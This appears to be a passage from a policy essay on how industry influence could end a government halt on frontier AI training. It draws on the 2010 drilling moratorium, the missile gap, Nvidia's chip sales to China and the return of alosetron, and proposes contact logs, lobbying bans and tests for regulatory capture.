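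A halt would have some of that inertia, because Congress would still have many committees and procedures at which opponents could stop a bill. But two other sources of inertia would be much weaker. Legislators usually ignore most issues because their attention is scarce, while a halt on the country's most valuable industry would be in the news every day. Existing policy also tends to reflect years of bargaining among the groups that care about it, whereas a new halt would disrupt contracts, data centres and jobs that companies had set up expecting training to continue.

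The advantage nearly disappears if one official can end the halt. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and lifting them needed no vote in Congress.

A halt may also weaken over time. The Progressive Policy Institute quoted the book's finding that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. Yackee (2010) noted in a review of the book that when policy did change, the shift was often major. A halt might therefore hold for two years and then end all at once, rather than in the stages its designers had planned.

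### The 2010 deep-water drilling moratorium

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers. In late May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month stop to work on 33 exploratory wells. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on June 22 a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the order because the department hadn't justified stopping every deep-water rig. Feldman had owned shares in Exxon Mobil until that morning. On July 12 Salazar issued a new order, backed by more evidence, that would last until November 30 unless he decided sooner that drilling was safe.

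Louisiana's politicians and businesses campaigned hard against the moratorium, and thousands of people attended a rally in Lafayette in July. Many of them had a real grievance, since they had done nothing wrong and stood to lose their jobs. In September the government estimated that the moratorium had temporarily reduced employment along the Gulf coast by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs.

On September 23 Senator Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, placed a hold on Jacob Lew, President Obama's nominee for budget director. A hold is a senator's notice that he or she will object to a quick vote, and it can delay a nomination for weeks. Lew had no role in drilling policy. Landrieu said she would keep the hold until the administration lifted the moratorium or changed it substantially. Salazar lifted the moratorium 19 days later, on October 12, seven weeks before it was due to end.

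The hold may have worked, but several other things in the same few weeks could also explain the date, alone or together. BP finished sealing the well on September 19. The department issued stricter rules on well design and safety equipment on September 30. The next day Michael Bromwich, who ran the drilling agency and had spent the late summer holding public meetings on the subject, sent Salazar his recommendations. The midterm elections were three weeks away.

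Landrieu's next step also suggests that this wasn't a simple trade. She kept the hold for another five weeks, complaining that the department was still issuing too few permits, and released it on November 18. The department didn't approve the first well of the kind it had halted until February 28, 2011, after requiring operators to show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed. By then Feldman had ordered the department to decide several permit applications within 30 days, which is another possible cause of the approval. The hold may have brought the announcement forward, but it doesn't seem to have led to drilling resuming quickly.

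Records from before September 23 would be the best evidence. If Bromwich's staff were already working towards early October, the hold probably made little difference, but if they had planned on late November and then changed the date, it probably mattered a great deal. Anyone designing a halt on AI should require officials to publish their working timetable and explain every change to it, so that outsiders can later make this comparison.

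The case also shows that pressure may come from someone with no authority over the halt. Landrieu couldn't lift the moratorium, so she delayed something else the president wanted. A developer could likewise look for a senator who can block a budget or a nomination, and a record of the developer's meetings with the panel would not show this.

### Influence over the wording of the law

Companies can also help write the law that governs the halt. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft would require no licence for evaluators, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise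 enough" and that the company would revise it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The court test matters most for a halt, because it puts the burden of proof on the government and sets it high. The word "imminent" could decide a case by itself. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon over the next year could be catastrophically dangerous, but a judge might not call the danger imminent. A safeguard that failed three times as often as the exit rule allowed might not meet the test either.

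A government could block a model to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic had been in a legal battle with the administration for months. That is a reasonable argument for involving a court, since a judge could guard against such punishment. But the law could provide the same protection while requiring the company to show that its safeguards meet a published standard.

Drafting bills for legislators is routine, and is the kind of help Hall and Deardorff described. The problem with this draft was its secrecy. Critics could object to specific clauses only after it leaked, and the company then promised a revision within days. A legislator who receives draft text from a company with a stake in the bill should publish it with the company's name attached.

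The White House's framework for testing new models raises the same problem. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington on August 4, 2026, to review a draft. The administration planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

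Forlini couldn't establish whether the reason was national security or a reluctance to hear from outside researchers. Officials could protect national security by withholding the details of the tests while still publishing which models the framework covers, who runs the tests and what happens after a failure. Outsiders can't check whether the companies weakened the framework without the drafts from before and after the meeting. The meeting alone doesn't prove that they did, and officials were right to consult them. But a framework written this way would be a poor basis for an exit rule, because the companies applying to resume would have helped to set a test that outsiders couldn't read.

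### Who supplies evidence in public

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and consider them before deciding. One worry is that companies flood this process with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this on 40 federal requests for comment about AI. They collected 13,698 comments and removed short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and files they couldn't use, which left 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then checked samples by hand.

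Tran and colleagues compared public comments of the same length and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. All types of commenter cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations produced more than half of these self-citations. The team found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

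This finding is encouraging for a panel that takes written evidence, but counting citations doesn't measure the value of the evidence. A developer's most important evidence would be its own test results, which it could describe without citing anything. The study also covers only public submissions, which will look weak if a company saves its best arguments for private meetings.

Tran and colleagues review studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also review a study by Love of 854 federal rules. In about two thirds of the cases where agencies referred to a comment, they didn't change the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to protect themselves in court. An open process therefore brings in evidence from a wider range of people, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

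### Rules for contact during a halt

US lobbying disclosure is too slow for a halt. Companies file quarterly reports, which are due 20 days after the quarter ends. The June controls lasted from June 12 to June 30, so the reports covering them weren't due until July 20. These reports list the agency and the topic, but not the official, the date or the request. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time on lobbying doesn't have to register, so a chief executive's phone call to a cabinet secretary may never appear in a report.

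A log for a halt should cover every contact about the decision, regardless of who it comes from. It should give the date, the people present, who asked for the meeting and what they wanted, and go online within two working days. In most Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule-making, anyone who argues a case to officials in person must already file a summary within two business days. The AI log should include calls from legislators and other departments, so that it captures pressure like Landrieu's.

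Private talks with the decision-makers should stop once a decision is pending. The FCC bars most lobbying for about a week before a vote, but that is too short when a company can prepare its campaign months ahead. The ban should start on the day a developer applies to resume, because waiting until the panel sets a date for its vote would allow lobbying in the weeks when it is most useful. It should cover the panel, its staff and any official who can overrule the panel.

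The drawback is that companies and officials sometimes need to work out a fix together, as they did before the June controls ended. That job should go to technical staff who don't advise or vote on the resumption decision. They could meet the developer as often as necessary, keep minutes and send the panel a written account. The evaluator should also remain free to question the developer, since cutting off those conversations would make the testing worse.

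Equal hearing should mean equal time for each side. If five developers and one consumer group each get an hour, the panel hears the case for resuming for five hours and the case against for one. It could instead give each side three hours and let the speakers on that side divide them. An ethics office should arrange the sessions, because Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that politicians' own offices will favour donors. The panel should also pay for experts on the poorer side, perhaps from the levy on developers. Every speaker should disclose their funding, because otherwise a developer's rival that profits from the halt could quietly fund most of the speakers against lifting it.

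Arguments and data should also be submitted in writing to a public file by a deadline, followed by two weeks for replies. Without the reply period, a developer could submit 5,000 pages on the last afternoon, leaving no time for anyone to respond. Details that would help an attacker can go in a confidential annex. A company that raises a new argument at a hearing should have to add it to the file before the panel can rely on it.

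When the panel decides, it should publish its reasons together with the log. For each exit condition, it should identify the evidence that satisfied it and answer the best objection. It should also say which outside submissions changed the decision and whose wording it adopted. That would be more informative than a list of comments received, which an agency can compile without taking any of them seriously.

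Campaign money is harder to control. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, the US government has been unable to limit companies' independent spending on elections. The Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn that legal framework, but a halt has to work under current law. An appointed panel helps because its members have no campaigns to fund, although the president who appoints them does. AI companies and executives can also give to a president's inaugural committee, as many did after the 2024 election.

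Direct gifts to elected decision-makers are easier to regulate than spending through super PACs. Under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, an investment adviser who donates more than a small amount to an official with influence over a public pension fund can't earn fees from that fund for two years. A similar rule could bar a developer from applying to resume work for several months after it or its executives gave money to an official who would decide on the application. The rule wouldn't cover super PACs, and a court might reject an attempt to extend it to them. The most realistic measure for super PAC spending is to require disclosure within 48 hours while the halt lasts.

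Penalties have to be large enough to matter to companies of this size. A $1 million fine for a secret meeting would be trivial, but postponing the developer's application by 30 days would cost it $1.5 billion at the hypothetical loss of $50 million a day. A delay would reward a rival that wanted the halt to continue, so a rival that holds a secret meeting should instead pay a fine based on its revenue, with no change to the timetable.

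## Checking the claim that a rival will get ahead

One submission the panel can expect in its public file is the race argument, that a rival will get ahead unless the halt ends. Officials use it too, and the Commerce Secretary appealed to American leadership when he lifted the June 2026 controls. It is hard to challenge, since much of the evidence sits in a competitor's data centres or an intelligence agency's files. But the argument needs five premises, and a panel can check them separately:

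| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The rival is not halted | The rival has agreed to stop too, or probably would if asked |
| The rival is close behind | A gap of many months on tests that nobody could train for |
| The halt is long enough to matter | A halt much shorter than the gap |
| The lead is worth the risk | No specific use for the lead that outweighs the danger of an accident |
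| Lifting the halt would preserve the lead | Rivals copy or steal each new model soon after it appears |

A developer's case depends on five premises, so showing only that China is close behind is not enough. If a panel thought each premise was 80% likely, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be only 33%. The real figure could be higher because some of the premises tend to be true together, but it can't exceed the probability of the least likely premise.

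Which rivals can continue during a halt depends on which companies and models it covers. The June controls covered only two models from Anthropic, so OpenAI and Google could continue at first, and the American lead over China didn't depend on Anthropic alone. A company in that position mostly has to worry about its American competitors, but it will be more persuasive if it warns about China.

### The security case for resuming

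In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American AI labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reasoning is that whoever has the best model finds the flaws in important software first, and defenders who find them first can fix them before anyone exploits them. A halt on American models would freeze the defenders' tools while the attackers' tools kept improving.

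The threat from rivals is real. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to the report, Firefox's developers had published the code for some security fixes but had not yet sent users the update. The model turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for sums of around $1,000.

Supporters of resuming also argue that a halt restrains only the people who obey it. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went further, arguing that governments could no longer keep AI abilities that aid cyberattacks out of the wrong hands. Uren thought the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States,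 Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had implied as much that week when they warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

This is a strong argument for letting the people who patch software use the best models early. It is a much weaker one for restoring access for everyone or training a more capable successor. Uren's point also weakens the claim that lifting a halt preserves a lead. If freely available models catch up within months anyway, lifting the halt preserves the lead only for those months.

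### Who makes the argument

Many people who warn about China would make money if the halt ended. The backers of Leading the Future use the warning, as do the companies that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. The warning also spreads easily. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that "China will assuredly catch us in AI" reaches more people because it is a simple story, while the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on technical ability.

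A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it, and some insiders have argued against their own employers' interest. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed "Pacing the Frontier", compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The panel should judge the evidence and treat the speaker's stake as a reason to ask for more of it. It could also ask what the company has told its investors about foreign competition. If a developer tells officials that its lead is about to vanish but tells shareholders that it is secure, it should have to explain the difference.

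### How much of a lead a halt would cost

Researchers estimate how far a model trails by finding the earliest leading model that scored as well on the same set of tests, then measuring the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 this way and got a lag of 3.4 months.

GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in that comparison, so about three months is a fair figure for the overall lead. For cybersecurity alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

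The simplest assumption is that a halt stops all American progress while Chinese developers continue at their present pace, so that each day of the halt costs a day of the lead. More generally, if the lead is *L* months and the halt lasts *H* months, the remaining lead is *L* − *s* × *H*, where *s* is the rival's speed compared with its earlier pace. The table uses *s* = 1 except in the last column, where the rival moves at half speed:

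| | Lead before the halt | After 18 days | After six months | After six months, rival at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3 months | 2.4 months | Rival 3 months ahead | Level |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | 3.4 to 6.4 months | Anything from rival 2 months ahead to a 1-month lead | 1 to 4 months |

An 18-day halt would shrink the overall lead by a fifth. The June controls lasted that long but didn't stop training, so they probably shrank it by less. The risk that a rival will get ahead is therefore a poor reason to skip three weeks of safety tests. A six-month halt on training that applies to only one country is much more worrying, because it could turn a three-month lead into a three-month deficit.

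These results depend on several assumptions, starting with the rival's speed. Developers who are behind learn from the leader's published methods and its models' answers, so they may slow down when the leader stops. They could also speed up, for example by hiring the halted companies' staff.

Comparisons of public models also miss whatever the companies haven't released. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. If American developers have unreleased models three months ahead of their public ones, the overall lead is six months, unless Chinese developers are holding something back too. The estimates also leave out China's closed models, which may be better than its open ones. A stop on release would let this private work continue, so the table describes a stop on training and research.

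The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, but only four to six months on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. On a general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. These estimates differ by months, so nobody could reliably measure the effect of an 18-day halt.

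Even an accurate figure wouldn't show whether the lead is worth the risk. In the earlier invented example, resuming ten days sooner added $3 billion of expected accident damage. Ten extra days of lead would have to prevent at least that much harm to justify resuming early, and whoever makes the claim should describe the harm it would prevent. A panel can try to estimate the value of "fewer successful attacks on hospitals" but not of "American leadership".

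### The missile gap

American officials have overestimated a rival before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and American policymakers began to worry that its missile programme had overtaken theirs (Parkinson and Potter, *Closing the Missile Gap*, 1975). Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

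That December, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 it forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 it put the actual number at 10 to 25, and it later lowered that estimate further, according to CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which includes a 1968 review by the analyst Howard Stoertz. The 1960 forecast was therefore at least five times too high, and perhaps twenty times. By the time of the correction, John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and won the presidency.

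No one had to lie to make this mistake. The Soviets kept their missile sites secret, and American planners needed numbers. Stoertz recorded that analysts refused to treat a lack of firm evidence of missiles as evidence that there were none. That was reasonable up to a point, but it meant that finding no missiles could hardly lower the estimate. Someone who argues that China must have a secret model because it would hide one reasons in much the same way.

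The estimates also matched the interests of the services that made them. For mid-1961, the Air Force had expected 200 Soviet ICBMs, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force operated America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more money. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so their lower figure suited them too, though it was also the closest to the truth.

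None of this proves that budgets drove the numbers, since each service's officers may have expected the Soviets to think as they did. But even after the evidence improved, the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from the new figures in the September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). He put Soviet strength at about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and expected about 250 by mid-1963, while the main text projected 75 to 125 for that date. The same document confirmed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe, which were a serious threat but not the one Americans had been arguing about.

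Outside advice had not prevented the error. The CIA consulted 40 missile advisers from industry, universities and elsewhere in government in 1958 and 1959, and invited dissent. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs, though not of shorter-range missiles, because they started from different assumptions. In April 1960 a small group of American officers reported that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site, but the main forecast was still much the same at the November election. Advisers are of limited use if they share the assumption that most needs testing, or if nobody has to respond to those who don't share it.

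### Nvidia and the chips for China

Bessent has said China is "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips. If he is right, restricting chip sales might protect an American lead for longer than ending a halt would. But the biggest chip maker stood to gain a lot from selling to China, and it used the race argument to seek permission to do so.

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described China as a $50 billion opportunity (Fortune, 2025). The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Commerce Secretary had told him to call whenever he needed the president or the administration,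 and that they were available "every single time". *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) credits him with successfully lobbying to loosen limits on chip sales to China.

Huang argued that American chips should keep their place in China because Chinese chip makers would otherwise grow strong without competition. In May 2026 he said that Chinese chip makers were doing well "because we've evacuated that market", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*. Critics also feared Chinese competition, but they opposed the sales because they thought American chips would help Chinese developers build better models. The administration replied that the chips on offer were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The two sides disagreed mainly about whether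 selling chips would preserve the American lead, so a panel needs to check that premise separately.

Events since then have been awkward for Huang's side. In September 2025 Chinese regulators barred the country's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). The US government then allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number requested, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But in July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

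*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China let in the first H200s in August, case by case, while its own manufacturers took over the market. Allowing exports could not make China depend on American chips if Beijing didn't want to. Huang could answer that the earlier controls had pushed Beijing away from American chips, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some people make this argument. It adds that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance, so the effect of the controls is hard to isolate.

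Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 but had stopped shipping them by mid-November. Huang resigned on November 12 after reports about his private relationships, one of which had raised national security concerns. Beijing called the spying allegations unsubstantiated, and they don't affect whether his argument was right.

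On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted China's remote use of American chips in other countries, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The H200 is still the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence. Congress is considering a bill that would give it 30 days to block individual licences, according to Forkast.

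The government also had a financial stake. Under the terms it set in January 2026, it could take up to 25% of the revenue from these sales, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. On third-quarter sales of $2.4 billion, that would be up to $600 million. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. This doesn't show that the money was the reason, but a government that gets a share of the revenue a halt would block shouldn't be the only judge of whether the halt is still necessary.

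### Security agencies as customers

A panel would normally ask the intelligence agencies how close a rival is, but those agencies may use the halted models themselves or buy from companies that want the halt to end. The Revolving Door Project reports that Oracle, whose first customer was the CIA, is helping the agency deploy generative AI, and that the Energy Department has ordered supercomputers from Nvidia and Dell. The Energy Secretary called one of those machines vital to "win the global race for AI dominance".

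An agency that estimates a rival's progress has a reason to want the halt lifted if it covers the agency's own tools, and kept if it exempts them. Fear of blame also pushes its estimates upwards, because the public will remember for decades that an agency missed a Chinese breakthrough, while an agency that predicted one that never came can usually say it was being careful.

The agencies should still be consulted, because they often hold the only evidence about a rival's secret work. They should supply that evidence but not write the estimate themselves. They should also disclose which halted systems they use and which interested companies they pay, and put any disagreement with the final estimate in writing.

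Secrecy makes all of this harder to enforce. Critics without a security clearance can't see the evidence, and those with one usually can't describe it in public. The missile estimates were secret too, but Stoertz noted that both defenders and critics of the administration used their conclusions in public. Voters therefore heard the alarming numbers without learning how weak the evidence was. Even the published text of the September 1961 correction leaves out lines about the new evidence behind it. An official who wants a halt to end could mislead the public in a similar way by declassifying one worrying report and keeping five reassuring ones secret.

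### A procedure for checking

The work should start on the first day of the halt, so that nobody can later claim there is no time for it. The steps could be:

1. Analysts with no stake in the halt write an estimate. It gives a range and a probability for each of the five premises, and separates what they know from what they assume.
2. A critic, whose job is to find the estimate's weakest assumption, writes a reply. The analysts must answer it.
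3. Three outside reviewers with security clearances read the secret evidence, including anything the agencies chose not to cite.
4. The panel publishes a summary with the ranges, the critic's main objection and any dissent by the reviewers.
5. Diplomats ask whether the rival would accept a matching halt, and report the answer to the panel.

The analysts could come from a national laboratory or university that doesn't depend on the companies or agencies involved. A team in an allied country could make a separate estimate, as Britain did with Soviet missiles. The first step already has political support. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47 to 0 for a bill to commission a report on China's AI capabilities, according to Mollenkamp's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

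Every estimate should include a forecast that people can soon check, such as the month in which a Chinese open-weight model will match the halted one on a named test. Analysts who repeatedly predict that the rival will catch up sooner than it does would then have a visible record of errors. The critic appointed to challenge these estimates needs a guaranteed fee and a fixed term, because the work is likely to annoy powerful people.

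The rival learns little from the published ranges, since it can already test America's public models and compare them with its own. The identity of a spy or the location of a satellite can stay in a secret annex. But if the agencies won't let any outside reviewer see the evidence for a claim, the panel should give the claim no weight. This rule will occasionally exclude a true warning, but without it an agency could end any halt by saying it knew something it couldn't share.

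In a real emergency, there may not be time for all five steps. But a two-week check shortens the lead by at most two weeks, and the panel could let approved defenders use a halted model during the check.

### Would the rival stop too?

The autumn 2026 talks between the United States and China show how little anyone has tested the premise that China would carry on. An earlier round in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue, while President Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At a White House summit that month, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Trump resisted limits (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). China's account of the meeting said that the two countries could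 continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that would work.

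A dialogue and an understanding about military decisions wouldn't stop anyone from training a model. Xi's statements suggest that he might consider more, but he gives up nothing by making them, just as a company gives up nothing by promising to pause if everyone else does. It would be wrong to tell a panel either that China has refused a matching halt or that it would accept one.

A serious test would be a specific offer that names which activity would stop, for how long, and what inspections each side would allow. China might well reject a freeze that left it three months behind but accept a shared ceiling that let it catch up first, so American diplomats should ask about both. Checking compliance would be difficult, though not hopeless. The Commerce Department's November rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, which could help reveal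 training on rented American chips, but not training on Chinese chips inside China.

Interested parties will try to influence the offer too. The heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were among the guests expected at Xi's state dinner in September, so the log of contacts should cover the diplomats who handle the offer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Unless the United States makes a fair offer, anyone who tells the panel that China won't stop will be guessing. If China refuses such an offer, the race argument will become stronger, and the panel should acknowledge that in its published reasons.

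## Judging whether a lifted halt was captured

After a halt ends, its supporters may say that the industry captured the decision, and the companies will say that the evidence justified it. Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. The accuser must define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be proved wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

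Carpenter and Moss set a high standard of proof because they think people diagnose capture too readily. They compare it to convicting a son of murder because he had argued with his father a few days before the killing. One of the most quoted pieces of evidence for capture is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of federal railroad regulation. Olney predicted that the regulator would come to share the railroads' view, but his prediction doesn't show that it did. Identifying who profited isn't enough either because, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, almost any regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

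For a single decision to end a halt, their standard can be broken into five questions:

1. What did the public interest require, on the evidence then available?
2. Did the decision depart from it?
3. Who pressed for the decision, and how?
4. Would the outcome have differed without the pressure?
5. What innocent explanation fits the facts as well?

The words "then available" in the first question exclude hindsight, because a decision's outcome doesn't reliably show whether it was made carefully. If the answer to the second question is no, the decision wasn't captured, however hard the companies lobbied for it. The third question covers everyone with an interest in the decision, since Carpenter and Moss accept that unions or activists can also shape a rule to benefit themselves.

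The fifth question helps reviewers avoid finding capture where there was none. A fact is useful to a reviewer only if it is much more common in captured decisions than in honest ones. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a decision was captured, then learns that officials met the company in private. If such meetings take place in 95% of captured decisions and 90% of honest ones, the reviewer's estimate should rise only to 21%. If the reviewer learns instead that officials dropped a safeguard without giving a reason, and this happens in 60% of captured decisions and 10% of honest ones, the estimate should rise to 60%.

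### Alosetron, a drug that came back

In June 2002 the FDA for the first time allowed a drug that had left the market over safety concerns to return, according to California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market*. Glaxo Wellcome, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline, had sold the drug, alosetron, as Lotronex. The FDA had approved it in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. The syndrome isn't life-threatening, but severe cases can keep people from leaving home.

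Doctors soon reported cases of ischaemic colitis, in which poor blood flow damages the bowel, and of constipation severe enough to block or rupture it. The company withdrew the drug on November 28, 2000.

The published injury figures for Lotronex vary widely. *Lotronex and the FDA* (2001), by Lancet editor Richard Horton, gave the figures as of the drug's withdrawal. The Los Angeles Times article *FDA Moving to Revive Deadly Drug* (2001) counted all reports that named the drug as the main suspect. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen gave an FDA panel a later total, which appears in Wolfe and Stolley's *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*. The FDA (2002) counted only ischaemic colitis and serious complications of constipation.

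| Source | Reports up to | Ischaemic colitis | Patients in hospital | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horton | November 2000 | 49 | 34 | 5 |
| Los Angeles Times | February 2001 | 72 | 296 | 11 |
| Wolfe and Stolley | December 2001 | 85 | 352 | 13 |
| FDA | March 2002 | 84 | 137 | 4 |

Wolfe added that the FDA saw a strong link to the drug in seven of the 13 deaths he cited. A reviewer who used only the highest row would get a very different idea of the danger from one who used only the lowest. All the rows probably understate the injuries, because doctors report only a small share of adverse reactions.

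Trials gave a better measure of the risk. The company estimated that one patient in 700 would develop ischaemic colitis. Zili Li, an FDA epidemiologist, called that figure misleading because it ignored how long patients took the drug, and he put the risk at one in 218 over three months. In one large trial, ten of the 1,819 women on alosetron developed ischaemic colitis within 24 weeks, and none of the 899 on traditional treatment did. If the drug had made no difference, the chance of all ten cases falling in the alosetron group would have been about 2%.

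FDA reviewers credited the drug with improving symptoms in 10% to 20% of trial patients. So for every 1,000 women who took it for about six months, perhaps 100 to 200 would have felt better because of it, and five or six would have developed ischaemic colitis. Someone with mild symptoms would be foolish to take that risk, but someone who couldn't leave the house might reasonably accept it.

The FDA drew much the same distinction in a letter to patients, *Lotronex Information* (2002). It thought the risks substantially outweighed the benefits for many people who had never taken the drug, and it put women with severe disease who had already done well on it in a separate group. On that evidence, the public interest probably required access only for severely ill women, under tight controls. This answer to the first question could be wrong. Paul Stolley, an epidemiologist who had worked at the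 FDA, argued in his testimony that no controls could make the drug safe, because its side effects resembled the symptoms it was meant to treat.

### The safeguards that fell away

The FDA's decision to let alosetron back on the market fitted that view of the public interest fairly well. The agency limited the drug to women with severe, diarrhoea-predominant disease for whom other treatments had failed. Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme and agree to report serious injuries.

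The details fit less well. In March 2002 an FDA staff review had compared the company's plan with a stricter one that the agency had suggested. According to Wolfe and Stolley, the company had left out five things:

- Only gastroenterologists could prescribe the drug.
- Patients would have to register.
- Pharmacists would have to register.
- Doctors would monitor patients regularly.
- Nobody without debilitating disease could have it.

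The following month an advisory panel recommended the drug's return, but only through specially trained doctors and with a national database of patients, according to Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panel, Amid Patients’ Pleas, Urges Clearing Lotronex for Sale*. The final programme still limited the drug to severe disease, but it let doctors vouch for their own qualifications and tracked patients through a survey. In 2004 Public Citizen's *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)* reported that only 42% of patients with a prescription had pre-enrolled in the survey and that 20% of prescribing doctors hadn't enrolled in the programme.

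Wolfe also wanted the FDA to consider keeping alosetron off the market and supplying it only under research rules. About 3,000 patients had received the diabetes drug phenformin that way, and about 1,000 the heartburn drug cisapride. Doing the same with alosetron would have reached some of the sickest women while producing better data. But Abraham and Davis's *Risk Management, New Drug Assessment and the adequacy of Health Protection* reports that the company, for commercial reasons, ruled out supplying the drug on compassionate grounds. The FDA couldn't force the company to make it, so the choice was partly between what the company would accept and no drug at all.

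### Who pressed for the drug's return

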